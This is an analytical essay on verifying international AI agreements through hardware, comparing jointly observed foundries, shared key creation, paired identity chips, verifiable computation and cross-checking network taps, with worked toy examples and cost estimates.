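In his 2023 study of nuclear arms control, Baker sketches how inspectors could verify a state's declared stock of AI chips. They would attach instruments to the chipmaking machines or their power supply to measure output, monitor the factory's purchases of materials, and put a permanent checkpoint at the gate, as the United States and the Soviet Union did at Votkinsk and Magna. They would also search the building for undeclared machines and compare its layout with the declared floor plan to find hidden rooms.

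Baker counts at least five layers of defense against chips at secret locations and three against tampering at declared ones. He tentatively considers the system highly reliable, but stresses that it isn't a policy suggestion. He wants to show that methods with nuclear precedents could work. His sketch assumes that every chip has a unique identifier, so it doesn't address the possibility that a factory issues false ones.

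*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests a simpler start, in which inspectors could calculate the most chips a factory could make from its floor area or number of lithography machines. They could also sample chips, perhaps halfway through production, to check for any functions the agreement requires.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would add employee interviews and inventory audits. Each company in the supply chain would document where it stored chips and to whom it passed them. Fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors would have few sites to cover. Scher and Thiergart believe most verification methods need years of development, but argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology. This favors factory inspections,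 which can use people and existing cameras.

The most detailed list comes from Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, part of a series commissioned by the British research agency ARIA. They propose pairing each AI chip with a small second chip, the guarantee processor, that checks what the AI chip does, and enclosing both in a tamper-resistant case. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), another part of the series, the devices would have to be fully open source before all parties could trust them.

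Aarne and Petrie propose locking the manufacturing equipment to the agreed design, so that each machine would need permission from an international representative to make anything else. Chips would be randomly assigned to test plants and tested by someone other than the manufacturer. Cameras would run continuously, and each major bloc would have perhaps one person on site at any time. Outside teams, including intelligence agencies, would try to corrupt the process, for a reward if they succeeded.

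Aarne and Petrie think that cheating would then be extremely difficult, even for a small number of chips. They expect that even an imperfect version would leave the factory a harder target than other parts of the system. This is plausible for a guarantee processor, which a dedicated plant could make with older technology, but less convincing for the accelerator itself, because TSMC's machines serve many customers. A machine that could print only one agreed design would stand idle between orders. If it often switched designs, the representatives would have to approve each switch, perhaps without knowing what the other customers' designs contained.

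In their RAND paper, Baker and colleagues rely more on the people in the factory. They propose whistleblower programs in which employees regularly meet inspectors in person, so that an employer can't quietly block contact. Employees could also review some of their employer's declarations in confidence, and an engineer who knew the true yield would immediately recognize a false figure. Baker and colleagues concede that a state could restrict the fraud to a few people it had vetted and kept under surveillance.

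Ansari (2026) is more cautious about timing in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative" and concludes that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. One of them, a meter inside the chip that counts its calculations, still requires research. Ansari cites an estimate that such functions would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to reach enough chips. Meanwhile, chipmaking may spread to more factories, which would make it harder to watch them all.

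Ansari also argues that inspectors should aim to detect tampering, as nuclear inspectors do, because nobody can make hardware impossible to tamper with. By that standard, observers in a chip factory would need only a good chance of detecting a fraud large enough to matter.

### A procedure from design to register

The proposals cover most stages of production, but a complete enrollment procedure also needs steps from other fields. Suppose a foundry prints 1,000 wafers with 60 dies each, or 60,000 dies in all. The last column of the table separates what researchers have proposed from what is inferred.

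| Step | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed design | Engineers from both states review the design and record a fingerprint of the final layout file | Review from Aarne and Petrie; fingerprint inferred |
| Counted wafers | Instruments count wafers at the machines; both states number the blank wafers and account for each broken one | Instruments from Baker; numbering inferred |
| Sealed transfer | Wafers travel to the test plant in tamper-evident boxes with one seal from each state | Packaging from Aarne and Petrie; double seal inferred |
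| Test | A separate organization tests every die and records a result for each position on each wafer | Separate tester from Aarne and Petrie; record by position inferred |
| Key creation | Each packaged chip makes its key with random numbers from both states | Inferred from Flashbots' suggestion of shared key creation |
| Two signatures | Each state signs the chip's public key; a chip with one signature is not enrolled | Inferred from Simmons's seismic stations |
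| Two registers | Each state keeps a full copy and compares its Merkle root with the other's every day | Inferred |
| Samples | The two states randomly withdraw one finished chip in 1,000 for testing, and image some of these | Rate from Aarne and Petrie; joint draw inferred |
| Rejects | Inspectors watch the factory destroy every failed die | Baker; Aarne and Petrie |

For the design review, Aarne and Petrie want engineers to justify each choice in writing, because a hidden weakness is easier to spot if its designer has to explain why the alternatives were worse. They mention the suspicion that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Each state should also compare the masks with the fingerprinted file, since the review only helps if the factory prints the design that was reviewed.

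Observers need to be at more than one plant, because they would miss the key if they stayed with the wafers and left before the final test.

Sampling one in 1,000 chips suits large deliveries better than small ones. A batch of 36,000 finished chips would yield only 36 samples. If the factory had altered 1 percent of the batch, those samples would include at least one altered chip only about 30 percent of the time. The states would have to sample this batch more heavily or combine it with others made from the same masks.

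Requiring two signatures stops either state from adding chips to the register alone, but it also gives each state a veto. An inspector could halt deliveries to the other side by refusing to sign, without making an accusation. The agreement would therefore need a time limit for objections and a sealed store for disputed chips. At $30,000 per chip, a batch of 36,000 is worth about $1.1 billion, so neither side could leave many batches in storage for long.

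### A key that neither state can calculate

*True2F* (2019), a tested protocol by Emma Dauterman, Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, already does something close to shared key creation for the small USB tokens that people use to log in to websites. A token's maker might have given it a predictable random number generator, so the user's browser also contributes a random number to the token's key.

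The method uses a calculation that is easy to do and impractical to reverse. Everyone agrees on a base *g*. The owner of a secret number *a* publishes *A* = *g*^*a*, using arithmetic that keeps only remainders. Multiplying two published numbers gives the published number for the sum of their secrets, because *g*^*a* × *g*^*b* = *g*^(*a* + *b*).

True2F combines numbers from two parties, the token and the browser. An AI chip could combine three numbers, one from the chip and one from each state. A toy example could use 5 as the base and keep the remainder after dividing by 23.

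1. The chip picks the secret number 6 and publishes 8, the remainder of 5^6.
2. The inspected state's device picks 3 and publishes 10. The inspector's device picks 7 and publishes 17.
3. Both devices give their secret numbers to the chip, which adds all three and gets 16, its secret key.
4. Anyone can multiply the published numbers. The result is 8 × 10 × 17 = 1,360, which leaves 3. The remainder of 5^16 is also 3, so this is the chip's public key.
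5. The chip signs a test message. If the signature matches the public key, the chip must hold 16, so it cannot have ignored either state's number.

With numbers this small, anyone could find the secret by trial and error. Real keys use numbers of about 256 bits.

Neither state knows the chip's 6, so neither can calculate 16. If the inspected state's factory has built a predictable generator and can work out the 6, it still needs the inspector's 7. The method's main benefit is this protection against an altered generator that no statistical test would expose.

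The chip has to publish before it learns the 3 and the 7. Otherwise, an altered chip could pick 10 as its own number, and the key would be 20, which the factory might have chosen months earlier. In True2F, the browser also locks in its number before it sees the token's, so it can't tailor its number to the token's.

The inspector's device also needs a direct connection to each chip, as it would for giving Ascend chips new keys. At a test plant, the factory's own equipment normally sits between the device and the chip and could record the 7, so both sides would have to examine the socket.

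The calculation would hardly slow production. A True2F login takes 57 milliseconds on the token, compared with 23 milliseconds for an ordinary login of the same type. The protocol runs on commodity tokens after a firmware change. Login times are only a rough guide to enrollment, but even if enrolling a chip took ten times as long as a True2F login, one station could process 36,000 chips in under six hours. Placing each chip in the socket and checking the connection would probably take longer than the calculation.

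### What an altered chip could still do

Shared key creation makes a file of ready-made keys useless and protects against a weak random number generator. But an altered chip could still leak the finished key, for example through the subliminal channel that Simmons found in digital signatures.

In True2F, the browser helps choose the random number in each signature and checks the result, so the token cannot use that number to carry a message. An inspector's device could do the same for a chip's attestations, but it would have to take part in every attestation. Even then, an altered chip could still sign a false account of its software with a valid key.

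A physically unclonable function (PUF) would not solve the problem either. Ulrich Rührmair and Marten van Dijk found in *PUFs in Security Protocols* (2013) that a malicious maker can build hardware that looks like a PUF from the outside but that he can simulate. Observers could see thousands of such chips give different, random-looking answers while the maker calculated every answer on a computer elsewhere. Someone would have to examine the circuit to look for the differences in size and power use that Azar and colleagues expect.

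Random numbers from both states would help less with such a chip than they seem to, because the chip would have to store them. If it encrypted them with a key from the PUF, a maker who could simulate the PUF and read the stored data could recover everything. Joint observation of enrollment therefore still depends on someone imaging samples, which is difficult with the most advanced chips.

### Six thousand missing chips

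A factory can also follow the key procedure perfectly but understate its yield. Suppose it reports that 60 percent of the 60,000 dies work, enrolls 36,000 chips, and lists 24,000 dies as rejects. If the true yield is 70 percent, 42,000 dies work, so 6,000 of the listed rejects are good dies that appear in neither register. Those 6,000 are enough for a project of the size that Baker and colleagues want to detect.

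The limits that Wasil and colleagues would calculate from floor area or machine counts would not reveal this, because the building, the machines and the 1,000 wafers are the same at either yield. Counting wafers at the gate wouldn't help either, because the 6,000 dies are on wafers that the factory declared.

The rejects themselves are better evidence. If a quarter of them are working chips, inspectors who retest 11 at random have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. Retesting costs almost nothing compared with imaging and damages no chips. It is only effective if observers seal the rejects as soon as they fail, before anyone can remove the working ones, and if the inspectors use test equipment and pass marks that both sides have agreed on.

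The pass mark could cause arguments. Chipmakers often sell dies with a few faulty computing units after switching those units off. A die that falls short of the commercial standard might still be useful in a secret data center, which has no customers to satisfy. Retesting would show that such a die partly worked, and the factory could truthfully answer that it could not have sold the die.

Destroying all the rejects avoids the argument. If inspectors watch 24,000 dies being shredded, the 6,000 good ones among them are destroyed too, and the false yield has only cost the factory money. A cheating factory would have to swap the good dies for something else first to keep the count right. The record for each position on each wafer would make this harder, because inspectors could check a handful of dies against their entries before destroying them. The factory would also want to keep some rejects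 to find out why they failed. An allowance of 1 percent would be 240 dies, which both sides could list and destroy later.

Baker suggests that old chips leaving service could instead be stored until they are obsolete. If the factory did the same with rejects, it would not have to shred them, but thousands of possibly good dies would stay in a guarded room for years.

The factory could instead print extra wafers and keep them out of the count. At a 70 percent yield, each wafer has 42 good dies, so the factory would need 143 extra wafers to get 6,000. Those wafers would have to pass through hundreds of production steps without appearing on the instruments or in the machine logs. Hiding them is much harder than faking test results, so inspectors with limited staff should put more people on the test floor than beside the printing machines.

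Memory purchases offer an independent check on the number of chips made, because AI chips need stacks of fast memory that usually come from a different company. If each chip takes five stacks, the declared 36,000 chips would need 180,000 stacks, and 42,000 chips would need 210,000. An order for the larger number would call for an explanation. But a state with its own memory maker could falsify the records of both the chip factory and the memory maker, and any factory could claim that it was building up a reserve.

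### Secrets, staff and money

A foundry would object that the observers might steal its methods. In August 2025, prosecutors charged three engineers over the alleged theft of secrets about TSMC's 2-nanometer process, its newest at the time. One of them had left TSMC for Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that makes chipmaking machines. The prosecutors alleged that he had obtained confidential information from former colleagues to help his new employer improve its etching machines and win business from TSMC. They sought a 14-year prison sentence for him.

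If Taiwan treats information for a friendly supplier this seriously, it seems very unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors onto the production floor. China would presumably feel the same about American inspectors at SMIC, particularly because American export controls aim to hold SMIC back. An American inspector who learned which machines limited SMIC's output would know which spare parts Washington should block next.

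However, the alleged theft was of process secrets, which an observer doesn't need to count wafers. Inspectors could stay where wafers enter and leave the production area, and cameras could show the wafer boxes without showing the machines' settings. Baker notes that inspecting the chipmaking machines might disrupt production more and raise greater concerns about secrets than inspecting the finished chips. The test floor is less sensitive, although observers there would learn the yield, which a foundry would rather hide from competitors.

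The design is harder to keep confidential because someone has to compare the layout with the agreed file. Open-source guarantee processors would reduce this problem, but the design of the accelerator around them would still belong to Nvidia or Huawei.

Few observers would be needed. Aarne and Petrie give the example of one person per bloc at any given time. Covering a post around the clock takes about five people, so two states observing three plants would need about 30. The INF Treaty allowed 30 inspectors at a single missile plant, where they had far fewer vehicles and doors to watch than a chip factory has machines. One observer per shift could supervise the seals and the key station but not much else, so the rest would have to be monitored with cameras and instruments.

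Reciprocity may be difficult to arrange. American observers could go to SMIC in China, but Chinese observers would want to see Nvidia's chips, many of which are made in Taiwan, and Taiwan might not be a party to the agreement. They could visit factories in the United States instead, but this would leave out the chips that matter most to them unless Nvidia moved production of those chips there.

Published estimates of the cost of joint enrollment are hard to find. The closest is Baker's rough calculation for inspecting AI chips already in use. Under deliberately unfavorable assumptions, he estimates that interruptions from inspections would cost about 0.006 percent of world output, compared with 0.002 percent for nuclear energy inspections. He assumes that inspectors can verify a factory's output without interrupting production, and warns that costs could otherwise be much higher. That assumption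 is the main uncertainty for joint enrollment. The American Trusted Foundry program is of little use for comparison because reviewers found no credible figure for the cost of its security alone.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, guess that AI developers would accept an extra cost of 1 to 2 percent for verification hardware in typical conditions, 5 percent if regulations required it, and 20 percent with strong political support. For a batch worth $1.08 billion, 1 percent is about $11 million and 20 percent is $216 million. The lower sum would probably cover the observers, their equipment and the destroyed samples, but it would not cover long stoppages at a leading-edge foundry.

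### Chips made before observation began

Joint observation covers only the chips that a factory makes after the observers arrive. The H100s that Nvidia shipped in 2023 and 2024 received their keys with no one from a rival state watching. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped half a million in 2023 and would ship between 1.5 and 2 million in 2024.

Aarne and Petrie would start with a census based on chipmakers' records and any existing government registers. They think it could achieve very high coverage relatively easily, because a few large companies own most AI chips and keep them in a limited number of data centers. Scher and Thiergart expect more difficulty, since millions of relevant chips already exist and, as far as they know, nobody has tracked them centrally. The smuggling cases support their caution, because an owner who bought chips illegally won't volunteer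 for a census. Aarne and Petrie also acknowledge that governments could pressure companies to falsify their records.

The census could miss far more chips than a factory might hide under observation. If it missed 5 percent of 2 million H100s, 100,000 chips would be unaccounted for, almost 17 times the 6,000 in the yield example. A government that expected an agreement would also have a reason to stockpile chips secretly before the observers arrived, because that would be easier and safer than cheating in front of them.

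Inspectors could enroll some older chips with new keys or tags, as they could with Ascend chips. Aarne and Petrie hope owners could send some chips back to have guarantee processors added. Scher and Thiergart estimate that such add-on devices would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install in large numbers.

Otherwise, the parties have to wait for old chips to lose their value. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in verification hardware would displace older ones from the most advanced AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after the manufacturers began work. Changing the designs would take one to four of those years, and the rest would be spent waiting for new chips to outnumber and outperform the old. They assume that the world keeps adding computing power as quickly as it has been. If the agreement slowed production, old chips would remain useful for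 longer, and a secret stock of them would be worth more.

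## Identity chips from rival suppliers: systems that need no single trusted foundry

Joint observation still requires two rival states to agree about one factory. Some engineers have tried to avoid this by designing systems in which each side relies only on parts from its own suppliers. One such system divides a secret key among chips from different makers, so a dishonest factory has only a useless piece.

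### A key that no chip holds

Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues (2017), in *A Touch of Evil*, describe Myst, a prototype device that creates keys and signs messages. They assume that nobody can reliably tell an altered chip from a good one, so they combine chips from suppliers with separate factories instead of searching for Trojans. The key stays secret as long as one chip is unaltered. Even if every chip is altered, the key is safe unless all the attackers pool what they have learned.

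When two states create a key together under the proposal for a jointly observed factory, both contribute random numbers, but one chip ends up with the finished key. In Myst, the finished key never exists in one place. A toy version with two chips can again use 5 as the base and keep the remainder after dividing by 23.

1. The inspected state's chip picks the secret number 3 and publishes 10, the remainder of 5^3. The inspector's chip picks 5 and publishes 20.
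2. Anyone can multiply 10 by 20 to get 200, which leaves 16. This is the joint public key. The matching secret key is 3 + 5 = 8, but neither chip learns it.
3. To sign a message, each chip picks a number that it will use only once. The inspected state's chip picks 7 and publishes 17, and the inspector's chip picks 14 and publishes 13. Their product is 221, which leaves 14.
4. A hash function turns the 14 and the message into another number, say 2. Each chip multiplies its secret by 2 and subtracts the result from its one-time number. The inspected state's chip gets 7 − 6 = 1, and the inspector's chip gets 14 − 10 = 4.
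5. The two answers add up to 5, so the signature is the pair 5 and 2. To check it, anyone can compute 5^5 × 16^2 = 800,000, which leaves 14. Hashing 14 with the message gives 2 again, so the signature is valid.

Before publishing their numbers in the first step, the chips exchange hashes of them so that neither can choose its number based on the other's. Each chip also has to reject any request to reuse a one-time number, because two signatures made with the same number would reveal the chip's secret.

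The prototype had 120 smart-card chips on one board, in 40 groups of three from different manufacturers. Creating a key took 303 milliseconds longer with three chips than with one. Signing took about 517 milliseconds whatever the size of the group, because the chips work at the same time. That excludes the 169 milliseconds the device spent preparing the one-time numbers in advance. With all 40 groups working, the board produced 77 signatures a second. Such chips cost roughly $1 to $20 each, so the board's 120 would have cost at most about $2,400.

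Mavroudis and colleagues also worked out how many bad chips a group could tolerate, and confirmed this on the prototype. The results for groups of three are below.

| Arrangement | Altered chips that still cannot reveal the key | Chips that can stop working without stopping the group |
|---|---|---|
| One chip | 0 | 0 |
| Three chips, all needed to sign | 2 | 0 |
| Three chips, any two needed to sign | 1 | 1 |

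The prototype required all three chips. To cope with ordinary breakdowns, several groups can share one public key, so 40 groups can survive the failure of any 39 chips. This does not protect against sabotage, because a dishonest supplier has a chip in every group and could shut down all the groups at once.

If each of three suppliers has a 10 percent chance of being compromised, and they fail independently, the chance that all three are compromised is 1 in 1,000. Independence is doubtful if the suppliers use the same design software or license the same circuits. Mavroudis and Svenda write on the project's website that other defenses against Trojans are still necessary, because at least one chip has to resist the attack.

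Rival states have an easier choice than a commercial buyer, because the inspector can use a supplier that his own government has vetted rather than estimate how trustworthy three foreign companies are. American inspectors could have these small chips made through the Trusted Foundry program.

### Two identity chips on one accelerator

An AI agreement could require two identity chips beside each accelerator, one from the inspected state's supplier and one from the inspector's. The chips would create a joint key, as in Myst, and both states would record the public key. At $1 to $20 each, the two chips would add at most 0.13 percent to the price of a $30,000 accelerator, not counting the work of mounting them. Half a second per signature would be fast enough for a daily challenge.

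| Failure | Would paired identity chips remove it? |
|---|---|
| Chip left out of the record | No. An undeclared accelerator never receives identity chips. |
| Copied key | Yes, unless someone extracts the secret from the other side's chip. |
| Predictable key | Yes. One good random number generator is enough. |
| One identity on two chips | Yes. Neither supplier can duplicate both secrets. |
| Altered circuit | Only in the identity chips. The factory can still alter the accelerator. |

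The exception for copied keys matters because the inspector's chips would spend years in the inspected state's buildings. The inspected state presumably knows the secrets in its own chips, so it would need to extract only the inspector's. Smart cards are designed to resist physical attack, and a laboratory would have to attack each chip separately. But a state that found a cheap way to read one chip could probably use it on thousands.

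The inspector's protection therefore comes entirely from his own chip. The other chip protects the inspected state, because the inspector cannot forge a signature without it. Two separate signatures, as Gustavus Simmons proposed for seismic stations, would protect both sides in the same way and be simpler. They may also be safer for a device that has to answer challenges for years, because the security proof for Myst's signing method covers only a small, fixed number of signatures, and its guarantee weakens sharply as that number grows.

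A joint signature does have one advantage over two separate ones, because it can block hidden messages. An altered chip can hide a message in its choice of one-time number, the kind of subliminal channel that Simmons found. If the inspected state's equipment forwards only the combined values, the random number from its own chip scrambles any message hidden by the inspector's chip. The equipment can also check each chip's partial answer against the numbers that the chip published, so both sides could see which chip caused a failed inspection.

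A valid signature shows that both identity chips took part, but not that they are attached to the declared accelerator. The inspected state could remove the chips, connect them to a cheap computer in the declared rack, and send the accelerator to a secret site. Mavroudis and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their device, Myst. Malware on a computer authorized to use Myst cannot extract the key, but it can have Myst sign false documents. The identity chips would likewise sign whatever software fingerprint the circuit board sent them.

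Measuring the response time would not solve this. A signal can travel through optical fiber to the other side of the world and back in 517 milliseconds, so the accelerator and its identity chips could be on different continents. The accelerator could sign a statement naming its identity chips, but its signing key would come from the factory that the inspector distrusts.

The accelerator and its two identity chips still need a physical connection that nobody can undo without leaving a trace. Inspectors could cover all three with a tamper-evident seal, similar to the resin tags they could add to Huawei's Ascend accelerators. They would then identify the accelerator largely by its seal. The identity chips would still allow checks over the network between visits, but only as long as the seal held. A packaging plant could instead put all three chips in one package, which would be harder to take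 apart, but then both states would want observers at that plant.

### A slow chip that checks a fast one

An accelerator with paired identity chips can still report false results. *Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) addresses this problem for ASICs, chips custom-made for a particular task. The paper describes a government whose own factories can make only old-fashioned chips. The government orders a fast chip from an advanced foreign factory and mounts a slow chip from a trusted factory beside it. The fast chip returns a proof with each result, and the slow chip checks the proof, which takes less work than repeating the calculation.

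The check works like a cross-examination. Suppose the fast chip has to add up the values of 2*x* + *y* + 3*xy* for the four cases in which *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1, and it reports a total of 9.

1. The fast chip adds up the cases for *y* and sends the result, 7*x* + 1. The slow chip puts in 0 and 1 for *x*, gets 1 and 8, and confirms that they add up to 9.
2. The slow chip picks a random number for *x*, say 5, which turns 7*x* + 1 into 36. The fast chip now has to send the original formula with *x* = 5, which is 16*y* + 10. Putting in 0 and 1 for *y* gives 10 and 26, which add up to 36.
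3. The slow chip picks a random *y*, say 4, which turns 16*y* + 10 into 74. It then works out the original formula once for *x* = 5 and *y* = 4, and also gets 74.

If the fast chip had claimed a total of 10, it would have had to send a false expression in the first step, such as 8*x* + 1, which agrees with the true expression at only one value of *x*. Unless the slow chip picked that value, the fast chip would have to send another false expression, and the last step would very probably expose it. With four cases, the slow chip saves no work, but each doubling of the number of cases adds only one round. The real system, Zebra, repeats this for every layer of a calculation and picks its random numbers from about 2 quintillion possibilities.

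Producing such proofs takes a lot of work, at least 100,000 times as much as the calculation itself in earlier systems. Wahby and colleagues saw that the gap between chips from old and new factories could be even larger. India's 800-nanometer chips, for example, were about 100 million times worse than the most advanced ones, measured by area multiplied by energy use.

Zebra's evaluation used simulations and a cost model, not finished chips. The main comparison paired a trusted 350-nanometer chip with an untrusted 7-nanometer one. The pair beat a trusted chip doing the whole calculation alone only when the factories were more than a decade apart in technology and the calculation consisted naturally of tens of thousands of additions and multiplications. The pair did two to three times better on large number-theoretic transforms, which are used in cryptography, and about twice as well on several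 hundred parallel elliptic-curve multiplications. The operator also needed regular deliveries of precomputed data from someone trusted. At 10,000 calculations a second, a 10-terabyte hard drive of this data would last a day.

AI workloads are far from meeting these conditions. They consist largely of additions and multiplications, which suits Zebra, but accelerators round the results, while Zebra works with exact whole numbers. Many AI models also use comparisons, which make Zebra's proofs much larger. Zebra's fast chip also needs separate circuits for every operation in a layer. Running a model with 13 billion parameters on 2,048 tokens (word fragments) takes about 53 trillion operations, so a layer of that model would not fit.

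The comparison also favors Zebra because the baseline is a 350-nanometer chip. A government that distrusts every advanced factory may be glad to beat that baseline, but an AI developer would compare Zebra with an ordinary accelerator. Wahby and colleagues concede that the overhead of verification is then very high.

Software proofs have since reached larger models. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* cites zkLLM, which needed 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100, an older accelerator, to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model on 2,048 tokens. The run itself would take an A100 less than a second. An inspector could still use such proofs on a random sample of declared runs. A hundred A100s could prove about 10,760 runs a day, and if every proof succeeded, the inspector could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.03 percent of the declared runs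 were false. But the proofs work with whole numbers, and reproducing an accelerator's exact rounding in a proof is an unsolved problem. The proofs also cover only recorded runs, so an accelerator could do secret work between them.

### Devices that check each other

Wahby and colleagues also mention the cheaper method of ordering the same chip from two factories and comparing the chips' outputs. They point out that this fails if the factories collude, a real possibility when so few can make advanced chips. Collusion is much less likely between suppliers loyal to rival states, since one of them would have to help deceive its own government.

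Cankaya bases a whole verification system on this in a 2026 working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American AI safety organization, and asks experts to find mistakes in it. Cankaya recommends that researchers put much less effort into processors that two rival states could both trust. One reason is that it is difficult to prove a chip contains no Trojan. Researchers have built Trojans by changing only the dopants, the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties. This adds no gates and leaves the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope can hardly detect it. Another reason is that the nuclear specialists searched for shared electronics for a long time, mostly without success.

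In the proposed system, each state trusts only its own devices, and they check one another as follows.

1. The inspector's device, a network tap, copies the traffic between a group of accelerators and the outside world. It computes hashes of the traffic and sends only these to the inspector. The owner of the data center keeps the traffic itself.
2. An optical splitter gives the owner an identical copy of everything the tap sends. The owner recomputes the hashes, and would notice if the tap had sent anything else.
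3. Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes at random. The owner has to supply the matching traffic to a set of isolated computers inside the data center.
4. These computers form at least three clusters, one trusted by the owner, one by the inspector and one by a third party. Each repeats the declared calculation and checks it against the rules. A verdict leaves the room only if the clusters agree.

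The tap could still hide a message in the timing or color of its light. To prevent this, the owner's equipment receives the signal and resends it with its own laser. Another splitter returns a copy to the inspector's device, which can confirm that the owner changed nothing.

Both sides have to trust the optical parts, but these contain no electronics that could be programmed to cheat. The simplest splitter consists of glass fibers fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. Other optical parts let light pass in only one direction. If either side became suspicious, technicians could swap out a part and take it to a laboratory at short notice. Nuclear specialists chose old processors and bubble detectors out of the same preference for simple equipment.

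Repeating AI calculations takes fast chips, which both sides may be unable to make without foreign suppliers. Cankaya would have a small trusted device send the inputs to a fast untrusted chip but withhold the owner's declared answer, so that an altered chip can't simply copy it. The device would then compare the chip's answer with the declared one. Like Zebra, this uses a simple chip to check a powerful one, but with a second calculation instead of a proof.

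The answers have to match exactly, so the owner must record details that affect rounding, such as the software versions and the number of requests the accelerators handled together. Cankaya says that keeping these records would not slow the accelerators much. A fault or a programming error could still make the clusters' answers differ, so the states would need a procedure for telling an accident from cheating. They would also need a limit on errors, because a device can leak one bit with each deliberate wrong answer.

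The arrangement depends on guards. Both sides would have to know who enters the data center, which devices they touch and whether anyone has moved a cable. Sensors would detect radio and sound signals that bypass the taps. Seals, PUFs and signing keys could add protection, but Cankaya would not rely on them alone.

An inspector would recognize an accelerator by its position behind a guarded cable and judge its work by the traffic, so the keys from the accelerator's factory would matter much less. A copied or predictable key would gain the inspected state little, because the system would never require a signature from that key. An altered accelerator could still compute something forbidden, but the results would have to get past the taps and sensors.

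### The missing count of chips

The system covers only the data centers that the inspector knows about. One commenter on the draft objected that rivals would at least need a chip-tracking method that both sides trusted. Otherwise, a government and its companies could together build a data center without the inspector's knowledge, and its traffic would not be tapped.

Cankaya agreed, calling chip tracking a very important problem that has to be solved first. But he left it out of the design because he expected the solutions to be more political than technical.

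This answer is frank but leaves a large gap. In the earlier example of a false yield, a factory hid 6,000 working chips among its rejects. Those chips could fill a secret data center even if every tap in the declared data centers worked perfectly. Inspectors' access to the factory would depend on politics, but once inside, they would still need technical methods for counting the chips.

Inspectors would nevertheless have less to do at the factory. If data centers did not rely on factory keys, inspectors would not have to watch the chips create those keys or check the sockets for recording devices. They would only have to establish how many working chips left the building and where those chips went. A foundry would probably find this easier to accept, although it would still have to reveal its yield.

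### Cost and readiness compared with observing a foundry

None of these systems is ready for use between rival states, and their published costs measure different things.

| System | What exists | Cost | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired identity chips | Myst ran on 120 smart-card chips | $2 to $40 per accelerator for the chips | A reliable way to attach them to the accelerator |
| Proofs of correct calculation | Simulations of Zebra; software proofs for a 13-billion-parameter model | 803 seconds of A100 time per proof | Exact rounding; detection of undeclared work |
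| Devices that check each other | A draft design; commercial network taps and splitters | Goal of under 10 percent of the hardware's price, ideally under 1 percent | Testing of the complete system; a count of chips |
| Observed foundry | Precedents at missile plants | No credible estimate | Access to the foundries; coverage of older chips |

The percentages for the cross-checking devices are what Cankaya thinks governments and companies would accept, and no one has measured the actual cost. For 100,000 accelerators worth $3 billion, they come to $300 million and $30 million. Every large data center would need taps, guards and isolated computers, whereas observers would have only a few factories to cover. Observing the factories could therefore be cheaper overall, provided it did not interrupt production.

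The cross-checking system has a clearer advantage in how soon states could use it. It works with accelerators that are already installed, including those whose keys nobody watched being made, and Cankaya wants states to be able to deploy it within weeks or months.

That schedule looks optimistic. Companies already sell taps that copy network traffic, and stock exchanges use them, but those taps do not have to withstand a hostile government. Cankaya acknowledges that nobody has built a tamper-resistant version of a device that removes hidden messages from network traffic. The isolated computers also need a source of power and a way to receive software that neither side could use to smuggle data out. Governments could start testing these parts in their own data centers before reaching an agreement, but they would need a foundry's permission to test joint observation inside it.
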